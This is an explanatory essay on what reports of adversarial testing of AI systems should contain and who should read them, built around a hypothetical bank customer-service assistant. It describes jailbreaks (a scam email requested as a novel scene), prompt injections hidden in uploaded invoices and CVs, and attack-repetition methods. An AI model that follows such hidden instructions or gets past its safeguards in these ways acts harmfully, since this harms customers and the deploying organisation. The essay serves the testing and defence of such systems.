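# Reporting the results of adversarial testing of AI systems: what a useful report contains and who should receive it

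## Adversarial testing and the decisions its report serves

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means deliberately attacking an AI system to find behaviour its owner does not want. Testers might try to make a chatbot reveal private data or help with a fraud, and they record what worked and what failed. Engineers then use the report to decide what to repair, and managers use it to decide whether the product goes live. Most of these readers took no part in the test and will never rerun it, so a misleading report can lead them to a bad decision even if the test was careful.

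*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red teaming" to the 1960s, when the US military used a "red team" to model the Soviet Union's behaviour and a "blue team" to represent the United States. Computer security specialists adopted the idea, imitating intruders to test an organisation's own systems, and AI companies borrowed it from them. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which started in 2018 with conventional security flaws and had covered more than 100 generative AI products by October 2024. In most such exercises now, according to *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues), organisers gather critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to provoke bad behaviour, and then use the evidence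 to fix the system and test later models.

### Who attacks, and what they attack

The attacks can come from a company's own staff, outside specialists, paid crowdworkers or another language model. Whom the testers were imitating usually matters more to a report's reader. Microsoft's team imitates scammers, but also ordinary users who trigger a failure by accident. In one operation, the testers posed as people in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful answer is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when an attacker works to get it, even if the words are identical. Readers can't take this difference into account if the report records the answer but not whom the tester was imitating.

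Testers can attack a bare model or a whole deployed system. The target system is everything under attack: the model with its instructions, filters, tools and data. Results for a bare model often don't apply to a deployed system. Microsoft's testers examined a video-processing service in which an outdated software component let an attacker upload a crafted file and potentially reach internal resources. The flaw was outside the AI model, so a test of the model alone would have missed it. Real attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not it is AI. A deployed system can also be safer than its model, because a filter may block an attack that works on the bare model. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that secure parts can combine into an insecure system, and that a system with proper controls can be secure even if some of its parts are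 not.

In a hypothetical case, a regional bank runs a customer-service assistant on a model it bought. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses a model in a product or service, and the company that trained the model is the developer. The assistant reads account records and documents that customers upload, and it can open a dispute over a payment. Testers set 60 attack goals, each a specific unwanted result such as showing a customer somebody else's balance, and made 10 attempts at each, for a total of 600. The developer may well have tested the model thoroughly before selling it, but it could not test the model with this bank's records and dispute tool attached.

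### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Two kinds of attack come up in almost every report. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful behaviour, such as refusal training, a filter or a limit on tools. For example, a customer jailbreaks the bank's assistant by getting it to write a convincing scam email, presenting the request as a scene from a novel. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material the system reads, which the system then follows. For example, a customer might upload a trader's invoice that contains invisible instructions for the assistant to open disputes against the trader's competitors. Here the customer is a victim of the attack and may never learn that it happened.

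In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text ordering the recruiter's AI to approve it. He explains that this is hard to stop because a language model receives its instructions and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Nothing inside the model firmly separates instructions from material to process, so the problem may never be fully fixed.

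A report has to define its terms, because two reports' counts of "prompt injections" can cover different things. The US standards agency NIST (2025) separates "direct" injection, in which the user types the overriding instructions, from the "indirect" kind in the invoice and the CV. It treats a jailbreak as a direct attack meant to get round restrictions on a model's output. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) define a jailbreak by its goal, which is to extract content that the model's safety training should make it refuse, and an injection by its method, which is to override the instructions of an application or its user. Under these definitions the two categories overlap, but neither contains the other. Getting a support bot to recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the company's own rules. Tricking a model that has been given no instructions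 into producing forbidden content is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there is nothing to override.

The distinction also affects who can fix each problem. If the novel trick works on a model, the developer can retrain the model. For attacks like the hidden text in the invoice, David C recommends assuming that some will get through and limiting what the system can then do. One rule of thumb is that a model processing material from a stranger should have no more privileges than the stranger. Under that rule, the bank's assistant could not open disputes while processing an uploaded file. The bank can build this restriction without waiting for the developer.

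### Proof that a failure can happen, and a measurement of how often

A single example of the assistant showing a tester another customer's balance is enough for the bank to know that this can happen, provided that somebody has reproduced it and ruled out a mistake. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and say that many exercises do not need to measure anything. Such a test can also find problems that nobody had thought to look for.

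The example does not show how often the failure occurs. Language models produce their answers partly by chance, so the same input may cause a failure on one attempt but not another. As Bullwinkel and colleagues note, one harmful response does not establish how likely that prompt, or a similar one, is to produce another.

Measuring how often attacks succeed takes a designed sample. An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of goals, that a judge (a person or a program) counts as successful. Chouldechova and colleagues treat it like the survival rate in a drug trial, which is of interest because it estimates something about patients outside the trial. A success rate likewise needs a defined population to describe, so the testers have to specify what counts as success, which range of attack goals they are sampling from, and under what conditions the attackers work. If they specify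 these badly, the rate can mean very little. One well-known study used 160 supposedly harmful prompts, among them a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the study's ten prompts about political activity, so a high success rate on those prompts is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

What the bank's 600 attempts at 60 goals measure depends on how the testers picked the goals. If they chose the 60 outcomes that worried them most, the results describe only those outcomes under those attacks, and do not estimate how many customer conversations will go wrong next month. Ten attempts per goal can also easily miss an attack that works only occasionally. An attack that works one time in twenty will fail all ten times in about 60 per cent of cases.

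Clean results cause the most trouble. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the standard warning that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low, especially when the testers had little access or few resources. Kaur (2026) quantifies this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose a reader is unsure whether a model produces harmful output on 1 prompt in 100 or 1 in 200, and a test of 520 prompts finds no harm. That result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a substantial factor of about 14. If the reader is instead deciding between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. With 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure when the rate is above roughly 1.3 in 1,000, and weaker when the rate is below that.

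Kaur concludes that safety tests are informative about some claims and nearly useless for others, and that testers should state which claims they are making. That seems right, but the calculation overstates the strength of the evidence from most real tests. It assumes roughly independent trials, and ten attempts at one goal are not very independent, so the bank's 600 attempts provide less evidence than 600 independent ones would. It also doesn't account for whether the test prompts resemble what customers and criminals will type.

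A report therefore has to state, near the top, whether it shows that failures can occur or estimates how often they do. Otherwise, a board may take a page of vivid failures to mean that failures are common, or "no critical failures found" to mean that critical failures are rare. In the bank's report, one sentence could largely prevent this misreading: "These tests show that the failures below can occur, but do not estimate how often customers will encounter them." A report can also give proof of failure for some goals and a measured rate for others, as long as it labels each result.

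### What reports have looked like in practice

Feffer and colleagues examined six publicly documented exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, along with 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming was for, how to do it or what to report. A few exercises had a specific aim, such as investigating risks to national security, but more had the vague aim of finding "harmful" behaviour. Crowdworkers had 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to look where harmful output was easy to get. Two developers described six or seven months of testing before release.

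Reporting was just as uneven. Three of the six exercises led to published examples of the harmful behaviour, and only one led to the release of a full set of 38,961 attacks. None came with a complete account of its cost. All six revealed problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Outsiders often could not tell whether the fixes had worked.

The survey could cover only what companies had made public, as the researchers acknowledge, and the companies' internal reports may have been much better. It also dates from 2024. But two years later, Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed jailbreak research and still found that definitions of the attack success rate were "frequently ambiguous", so the problem has lasted at least in published research.

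Feffer and colleagues want a report to cover, at minimum, the resources the test used, whether it met goals set in advance, what fixes followed, and what other evaluations the system has had. Their proposed checklist for testers also comes close to distinguishing proof from measurement, since it includes a question about whether the exercise aims to illustrate a handful of possible weaknesses, find a broad range of them, or assess the risk of a specific one.

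### The readers and their decisions

The same test feeds several decisions, and the people making them need different things from the report.

| Reader | Decision | What the reader needs, in the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | What to fix, and in what order | The exact steps that made the assistant misbehave, and where in the system the attack got through |
| Product owner | Whether to release the assistant, delay it or limit it | The failures that remain, and which of them would disappear if the assistant could not open disputes |
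| Board | Which risk to accept | The possible harm to customers and to the bank in plain words, and how sure the testers are |
| Developer | Whether to change the model or its safeguards | Evidence that the weakness lies in the model and could affect other deployers |
| Regulator | Whether the bank has met its duties, and whether to step in | What the testers covered and left out, what they found, and what the bank did about it |
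| Public | Whether to rely on the assistant | An honest account of what the test covered and which problems are still open |

Engineers depend on the detail in the report because someone else often found the problem. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes.

The product owner reads the report under pressure. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study, reports that testing tends to come as "the last pass", after development has finished, so any serious finding means expensive rework and meets resistance inside the company. A vague finding is easy to dismiss at that stage. The bank's product owner needs to see what a narrower release would look like, because an owner who can only launch everything or nothing will tend to launch.

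The board will face some risk whatever the engineers do. David C argues that risk owners must understand that no product will remove prompt injection entirely, and that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Sinha and colleagues point out that many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, whereas a small code change often fixes an ordinary software bug. The developer may only be able to make an attack harder, and may need to coordinate with many other companies that use the same model.

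Companies sometimes write too narrowly for regulators. *Organization Matters* describes testing that covers only the minimum an outside authority has set. One participant's job was to check that a social media platform's bot did not use words from a banned list. A regulator could read an accurate report on that test and learn almost nothing about what else the bot might do.

Members of the public mostly cannot act on technical detail, but they bear the consequences when the assistant fails. Singh and colleagues argue for treating them as stakeholders in the evaluation who help decide what counts as harm. Feffer and colleagues more modestly ask that reports name the significant risks the testers knowingly left unexamined. A customer of the bank who depends on a screen reader, or who writes to the assistant in Polish, could then find out whether anyone had tested it for people like them.

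## What the report must say about the test

A complete report of an adversarial test has ten parts. Few people read all ten, so readers should be able to go straight to the part they need.

| Part | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Summary | What did the test show, and what should happen now? |
| Scope | What did the testers attack, and what did they leave alone? |
| Method | Who attacked, with what access, for how long and under what instructions? |
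| Results | How many attempts or goals succeeded, and who or what judged them? |
| Findings | What exactly went wrong, and how can an engineer make it happen again? |
| Severity | How much harm could each finding do in this deployment? |
| Fixes | What has the organisation changed, and does the attack still work? |
| Limits | What can a reader not conclude from this test? |
| Conflicts of interest | Who paid the testers, and who gains from a good result? |
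| Distribution list | Who receives which version of the report, and when? |

Software can already produce some of this. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an automated testing platform that logs every prompt, response and score, along with the timing and the model's identifier. The platform then uses the log to create a record of each weakness, with a severity grade, the evidence and a link to the full conversation. But the log contains only what the testers tried, so somebody still has to explain what they didn't try, what they assumed about the attacker and what instructions they worked from. Those facts can determine whether a result is alarming or reassuring.

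### The system under attack

A product name does not identify a model, because a developer can update the model and keep the name. Even researchers record model names inconsistently. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, had to reconcile sources that variously used "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". If the bank's report gives only the product name and the developer updates the model a month after the test, the board could unknowingly approve a model that nobody has attacked.

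System instructions are the text that a deployer gives the model before every conversation. The bank's instructions include a rule against discussing one customer's account with another, which may have stopped many of the attacks. If the report omits the instructions, a product manager who later shortens them to make the assistant friendlier won't know that the test results may no longer apply. The report can include the full text in an annex, or give a version number if the text is confidential.

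A report that doesn't list the active filters can mislead its readers. They may wrongly assume that customers would see the same unfiltered outputs as the testers, or they may credit the model with good behaviour that comes from the filters. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem in published safety results, where a developer that reports only tests with safeguards in place can make a model look less dangerous than it will be once somebody finds a jailbreak. If there is time, it is better to test both with and without the filters and label the results.

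The assistant's tools determine what a successful attack can do. If the testers had worked on a copy of the assistant with the dispute tool disconnected, instructions hidden in an invoice might have produced odd text but could not have opened a dispute. The statement "no unauthorised disputes opened" would then have been true whether or not the assistant was vulnerable. Data matters in the same way, since an assistant connected to an empty database has no balances to leak.

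The test dates show which attacks the testers could have known about. A test that ended in October did not include a jailbreak published in November. The dates also let an engineer check whether anyone changed a filter during the test. If so, the attempts before and after the change tested different systems, and a combined success rate doesn't accurately describe either one.

### The attackers and their effort

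Testers always assume something about the attacker's knowledge and access, even if they don't write it down. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a NIST draft, offers common terms for attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for written red-teaming requirements matched to particular adversaries, from persistent criminal groups and other non-state attackers to well-funded states. A team imitating a state would get insider credentials, access to the buildings and full knowledge of how the system works.

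A report on a regional bank's AI assistant has to state what the testers knew and what access they had. If they read the assistant's system instructions before attacking, their successes are weaker evidence of what an ordinary customer could do. If they had only a customer's login, their failed attacks don't show whether a dishonest employee could succeed.

The testers' skills affect what their results mean. If beginners break a system, the problem is serious because almost anyone could do it, but if they fail, the reader learns little. *AI Security Priorities* recommends that teams attacking AI companies combine conventional security expertise with knowledge of AI systems. A bank should also add someone who understands fraud, because a jailbreak specialist might concentrate on getting the assistant to write offensive text and never think of using the dispute tool to hold up a competitor's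 payments.

Readers need to know how many hours the testers spent, because "no serious failures found" is much stronger evidence after two weeks of testing than after an afternoon. They also need the number of attempts and a definition of an attempt. One team may count each message as an attempt while another counts a whole conversation as one, so 600 attempts in one report can represent far more work than 600 in another.

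The report should also count the attempts that the testers discarded, or at least mention them in a note beside the count. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, recommends in its *Best Practice* guidance that evaluators document each change they make to a test, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The advice concerns automated tests of what models can do, but it suits adversarial testing at least as well, because attackers constantly adjust their approach.

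The report should say which languages the testers used, a detail that is easy to forget when everyone on the team speaks the same one. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Polish, and if the report doesn't mention languages, readers will probably assume the results apply to every customer.

The report should separately list what the testers did not test, with the reason for each omission. If a report describes only failures, readers can't tell an untested area from one where the testers found nothing wrong. The reasons matter because they affect what the bank can do about the omissions. The bank can pay for more time if the testers ran out, but it may have to renegotiate its contract if the developer refused permission for an attack.

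The bank's report describes the test like this:

| Item | Entry in the bank's report |
|---|---|
| Model version | The developer's version of 12 August 2026, with automatic updates off |
| System instructions | Version 14, the text due to go live, copied in an annex |
| Filters | The filter on outgoing messages was on. The lock that ends a chat after repeated refusals was off, so that testers could keep going |
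| Tools and data | Account look-up, document reader and dispute tool were all on, in a copy of the bank's systems with invented customers |
| Dates | 5 to 16 October 2026, with no changes to the system during the test |
| Attacker's knowledge and access | A customer with an ordinary login, or a stranger whose file a customer uploads. Neither has seen the system instructions |
| Testers' skills | Two security testers with experience of attacking language models, and one fraud investigator |
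| Time | 120 hours in total |
| Attempts | 600, with 10 at each of 60 goals. One attempt is one conversation of up to 20 messages. The testers discarded none |
| Choice of goals | The 60 outcomes that most worried the bank's fraud and complaints staff |
| Languages | English only |
| Left out | Polish and other languages (no tester spoke them), use with a screen reader (no time), attacks by bank employees (outside the budget) |

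This fits on a page, and a careful reader can draw several conclusions from it. The testers spent an average of 12 minutes on each attempt, so a criminal who works on one goal for a week may do better. Some of the testers' successes may be harder to repeat against the live assistant because it will have the chat lock on. The bank has no evidence about customers who write in Polish.

### How the testers' instructions change the results

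Published reports often omit the testers' instructions, although recent evidence suggests that these affect the results nearly as much as the choice of model does. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on automation. The instructions and the arrangements around them differed in thirteen ways, including the instructions' length, how narrowly they named a risk, and whether they gave examples or defined harm.

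The instructions given to testers varied widely. One exercise simply asked people to "make the AI behave badly", while another named a risk area and its subcategories. Instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words, and time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some teams published their instructions in full, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and some reports mentioned red teaming without describing the instructions. Two teams could therefore look for the same kind of harm in the same system but give their testers almost entirely different directions.

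The researchers then tested how much this matters. They took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets in total. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the next named loss of life, and the most specific added an emphasis on instructions for making the poison ricin.

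An attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each of the 45 sets of instructions and refined them with PAIR, an established automated method. The researchers used these prompts against five main target models, all with publicly available weights, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each response out of ten, and a score of six or more counted as a success. Some of the targets' responses failed, which left 20,812 valid results. Only the target and the instructions varied.

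| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Explicit definition of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Detail about the risk | 18.3% broad, 16.1% intermediate, 17.3% specific |

Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacking model a pattern to imitate, whereas a formal definition of harm may trigger a refusal. They also suggest that short instructions let the attacker draw on its training and long ones supply useful context, while medium-length ones restrict it without helping much. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

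The average success rates at each level of detail hide large differences between harms. For harm to autonomy, success fell from 19.2 to 15.3 per cent as the instructions went from broad to specific. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7 to 16.0 per cent at the intermediate level, then rose to 22.7 per cent. Against GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded target, 13.9 per cent of attacks succeeded when the instructions named physical harm in general, but only about 5 per cent did when they named loss of life or ricin. A tester who asks only about notorious dangers can therefore overestimate a model's safety, because those are the requests it is best at refusing.

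Changing the risk named in the instructions affected the odds of success almost as much as changing the target model, shifting them by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for the model. From a starting success rate of 16 per cent, those factors would give roughly 19 and 20 per cent. So if two reports give success rates a few percentage points apart, the reader can't tell whether one model is safer or the teams had different instructions.

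The researchers assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail, so they can attribute differences in the results to either with some confidence. They only observed how the results varied with length, examples and definitions, so those effects are less certain. Examples and definitions came with the five original texts, and other differences among those texts may have contributed to the gap between 21.7 and 14.4 per cent. The two odds factors are rough because they are based on three kinds of harm and five models.

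A single judge scored every response, so any consistent error in its scoring would affect all the rates. The attackers were language models following instructions that organisations had written for people, and people might respond differently. Still, the main patterns held when the researchers repeated the work with a proprietary frontier model as both attacker and target.

People often rank models, or announce improvements, on differences of five or ten percentage points in success rate. Differences of that size mean little unless the tests used the same instructions. Feffer and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that a success rate reported without its instructions is "uninterpretable", because a system that fails in 90 per cent of attempts has a serious problem under any reasonable wording.

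They advise disclosing the instructions to the people who have to interpret the results. If the exact text could help attackers, a report can describe it along the thirteen dimensions instead. They also point out that when an exercise finds few harms in some area, the result partly reflects the instructions. The bank's testers worked from two pages that listed the 60 goals, gave two worked examples of attacks and did not define harm in general terms. The bank puts those pages in an annex and gives them to whoever repeats the test, so that new wording can't explain a lower success rate next time.

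### What carries over from the STREAM standard

STREAM, the most developed checklist for this kind of report, covers a related type of test. It sets out what a developer should report about chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, used to test whether a model knows enough to help somebody build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies, and they cite the CONSORT guidelines for clinical trials as a precedent. Like CONSORT, STREAM assesses how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a poor test with a full description can score well.

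STREAM has six groups of questions. Most of them have a counterpart in adversarial testing.

| STREAM group | What a benchmark report should give | What an adversarial testing report should give |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat in question, the scores that would establish or rule out a dangerous capability, and a sample question with a response | The harm behind each goal, the results that would block a release, and a sample attack with the response |
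| Test construction, grading and scoring | The number and type of questions, the scoring method, and how well graders agree | The number of goals and attempts, the definition of success, and how well judges agree |
| Model elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards in force, and the techniques used to get the model's best performance | The exact target system, the safeguards in force, and the attack techniques |
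| Model performance | Typical and best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | Success rates, the uncertainty, and results with each safeguard on and off |
| Baseline performance | How human experts score on the same questions, or another comparison | How an earlier version of the system, or the service it replaces, stands up to the same attacks |
| Results interpretation | The conclusions, what would have changed them, predictions about the near future, time allowed for interpretation, and any disagreements | The same |

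The questions on interpretation may be the most useful to borrow. McCaslin and colleagues want a report to state what evidence would have proved its conclusions wrong, and whether the developer wrote that down before the test. The bank could record in September that it will not launch the assistant if any attack reveals one customer's balance to another. If it sets the rule in late October, when it already has the results and the launch is a week away, it will be tempted to choose a rule the assistant already meets.

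Baselines are harder to apply here, because human experts can sit a biology test but there is no obvious human score for resisting prompt injection. The bank could compare the assistant with its telephone service, which fraudsters also try to fool. The board could then see whether the assistant adds to a risk the bank already runs.

STREAM omits several things that an adversarial testing report needs, mostly because a benchmark has no attacker. Its checklist doesn't cover the attacker's assumed knowledge and access, the testers' skills, hours and instructions, the tools and data connected to the model, or the languages the testers used. Because a benchmark produces a score rather than a list of faults, STREAM also has no place for individual findings, their severity or their fixes. A team that filled in the STREAM template for the bank's test would describe the scoring well but leave out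 most of what an engineer needs.

### How published reports measured up

Developers' reports had large gaps when checked against the STREAM checklist. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the checklist: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully met 8 of 23 criteria, and at least one partly met another 8. No report met the other 7, even partly.

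Those totals combine the best parts of all three reports, and any single test fared worse. The best-documented test in OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Anthropic's and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind's. None of the three gave an example question from a benchmark, a full account of the techniques used to get the model's best performance, or concrete conditions that would have overturned the developer's conclusions.

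One case in the study shows how a missing detail can change a conclusion. OpenAI's report gave o3 and the earlier o1 the same score, 59 per cent, on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. It noted that the model had to pick a single correct answer, but did not explain that this made the test easier and could have hidden a difference between the two models. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. A reader of the original report could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this work.

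Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro left out human experts' scores and compared the model only with other Gemini models. Readers could see that the model had improved, but not whether it had reached a worrying level. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison was imperfect on one test because the experts had taken a harder version.

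The study is small and now rather old. Developers published all three reports before STREAM existed, so they could not have followed it. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti also helped write STREAM, though they invited each company to challenge their assessment before they settled it. They chose reports that were already among the most detailed, which suggests that the wider field was doing worse. They also thought reporting was becoming more detailed over time. Because STREAM excludes red teaming, the study doesn't show how well the three reports described their adversarial tests.

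*Evaluation Cards* reports a newer and much larger check, again on benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and built a framework for reporting a test, from its design to the publication of its results. They then applied part of it automatically to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same thing, the outsiders supplied 16.6 per cent of these settings and the developers supplied none.

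Repeating tests matters because results often differ. When more than one organisation had reported the same measurement, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 per cent threshold in about half the cases. The figures depend on what the underlying databases had captured, so developers may have published some of the missing settings elsewhere. But benchmarks should be easy to repeat, since anyone with the questions and settings can run them again. A test that relied on three people's ingenuity over two weeks will be harder to repeat, even with a perfect description.

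Reuel and colleagues made every field optional because evaluators have not widely taken up longer forms. That is reasonable for a public database, but it would suit the bank less well, because testers could leave blank the items that would make their work look thin. The bank would do better to require an entry for every item and accept "not tested" or "not recorded".

### Newer drafts and standards

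No published standard yet covers what an adversarial testing report should contain. McCaslin and colleagues called STREAM "version 1" and planned to update it, but they do not seem to have published a version that includes red teaming.

NIST has come closest among government agencies. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. One of the draft's three sections covers analysing and reporting results, and its intended users include deployers and developers. The draft covers only automated benchmarks. The comment period closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version.

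NIST said at the time that it expected to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. The next in line was not adversarial testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from 24 November, invites comments until February 2027 on a draft about uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with a model's help than without it. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.)

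The International Network's July 2026 guidance leaves a similar gap. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as the Network's first best-practice document. The guidance explicitly excludes "red-team testing" and the interpretation of results, though it says the Network may address such areas later.

The closest match is *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, a planned technical specification on red teaming from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Its scope includes "procedures for documenting and reporting red teaming findings" and covers all types of AI system. ISO and IEC registered the project in April 2025 and have not yet published the document. Part 8 of the same series will cover systems that take text and produce text, like the bank's assistant. It will include red teaming,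 the interpretation of results and documentation, but it is also still a working group's draft. Only the general overview, Part 2 (2025), is on sale.

The bank therefore has to write the items into its testers' contract, rather than just tell them to follow a standard. It has to do this before the test starts, because nobody can reliably reconstruct hours, discarded attempts or filter settings afterwards.

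## Reporting how often attacks succeed

A single test can produce two very different attack success rates. Suppose testers make ten attempts at each of two goals, and succeed twice at the first and never at the second. The rate is 10 per cent per attempt (2 of 20) but 50 per cent per goal (1 of 2). The rate per attempt matters more when an attacker gets few tries, perhaps because a bank blocks accounts that behave oddly, and the rate per goal matters more when an attacker can keep trying without penalty. A report should give both, since readers can't work out one from the other.

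Chouldechova and colleagues point out that in jailbreak research, an "attack success rate" is normally the share of goals achieved, although the name suggests the share of attacks that succeeded.

### How repeated attempts raise the rate per goal

A rate per goal means little without the number of attempts at each goal. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and assume that attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is therefore

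1 − (1 − p)^K

If an attack works 1 per cent of the time, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts is just under 10 per cent. In a hundred attempts, the chance is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Two teams could test the same system equally well and report "10 per cent of goals broken" and "63 per cent of goals broken" because one made ten attempts at each goal and the other made a hundred.

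The formula applies to one goal with one value of p, and it gives wrong results if p is an average over many goals. Suppose attacks achieve one goal 10 per cent of the time and never achieve another. The average is 5 per cent, so the formula predicts that 99 per cent of goals will be achieved within 100 attempts, when in fact only half will be.

Real results show the same shortfall. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported tests by Gray Swan on an Anthropic model from late 2025. Attackers succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. Starting from 4.7 per cent, the formula predicts 38 per cent for ten attempts and 99 per cent for a hundred. The most likely explanation is that some attacks were harder for the model to resist than others. The formula can also underestimate the rate, because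 an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt. Since it can be wrong in either direction, testers who want a rate for 100 attempts have to measure it directly.

### Comparisons that count different things

Published comparisons sometimes set one attack's success rate over many attempts beside another's success rate from a single attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a jailbreak study that reported 89 per cent success for its own method and 31 per cent for an established rival, both against Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model. For its own method, the study sampled eight responses to each harmful request under each of 49 settings, or 392 in all. A scoring program then picked the response that looked most harmful, and the attack counted as a success if the judge agreed that it was harmful. The rival method took 500 steps to refine a string of text to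 add to the request, but the jailbreak researchers then sampled only one response.

A request that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The new method may still be better, but we can't conclude that from the figures of 89 and 31. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that also gives the rival 392 tries, using strings from different steps of its search.

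They then reran part of the study to see how the settings affected the success rate. With one response per request, the rate stayed at about 20 per cent under almost all settings. With 49 responses per request, it rose as they raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. The extra randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave a slight chance to others that had practically none, and with 49 tries a slight chance is often enough for at least one success.

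Plain repetition was a strong attack by itself. The researchers took 160 requests from a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one, unaltered, 50 times to Llama 2 7B at a high temperature. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had reached 88 per cent on that model, and most of the others were below 60 per cent. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. The 83 per cent is also poor evidence of danger, because many of the requests were fairly harmless. But the result is a good reason for anyone presenting a new attack to show first that it beats sending the same request 50 times.

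### Mistakes by the judge

All these rates depend on a judge, and judges make two kinds of mistake. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts that it flags by mistake. If a is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate that a test will report on average as

expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

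The first term covers real successes that the judge labels correctly, and the second covers failures that it labels as successes. When attacks rarely work, the second term can be larger than the first. A judge with a false-positive rate of 3 per cent will give a success rate of about 3 per cent for a system that nobody can break.

The formula also shows how two equally safe systems can get different scores. In an example from the paper, half of all attacks succeed against each system, and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both. On the first system, the judge catches 90 per cent of successful attacks and wrongly counts 30 per cent of failed ones as successes, so the system scores 60 per cent. On the second, it catches 76 per cent of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16 per cent of failed ones, so the system scores 46 per cent. People tend to quote the judge's overall accuracy,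 which does not reveal this difference.

Judges' error rates vary between target systems. Two judges often mistook a particular way that Claude 2.1, an old Anthropic model, responded safely for harm, but they rarely made this mistake with other models. Attacks that add nonsense text to a request may confuse the target so that it rambles, and judges also tend to flag rambling answers as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want judges' error rates reported separately for each target system and attack method.

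*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents, meaning models that carry out tasks in several steps. A judge's error rates can depend on the record of steps it reads, so they generally don't carry over from one agent to another. The paper recommends having people audit a random sample of runs, and reporting a range of possible ranks when there isn't enough evidence to determine the order. Its procedure has not yet been tested on real agent evaluations with live judges.

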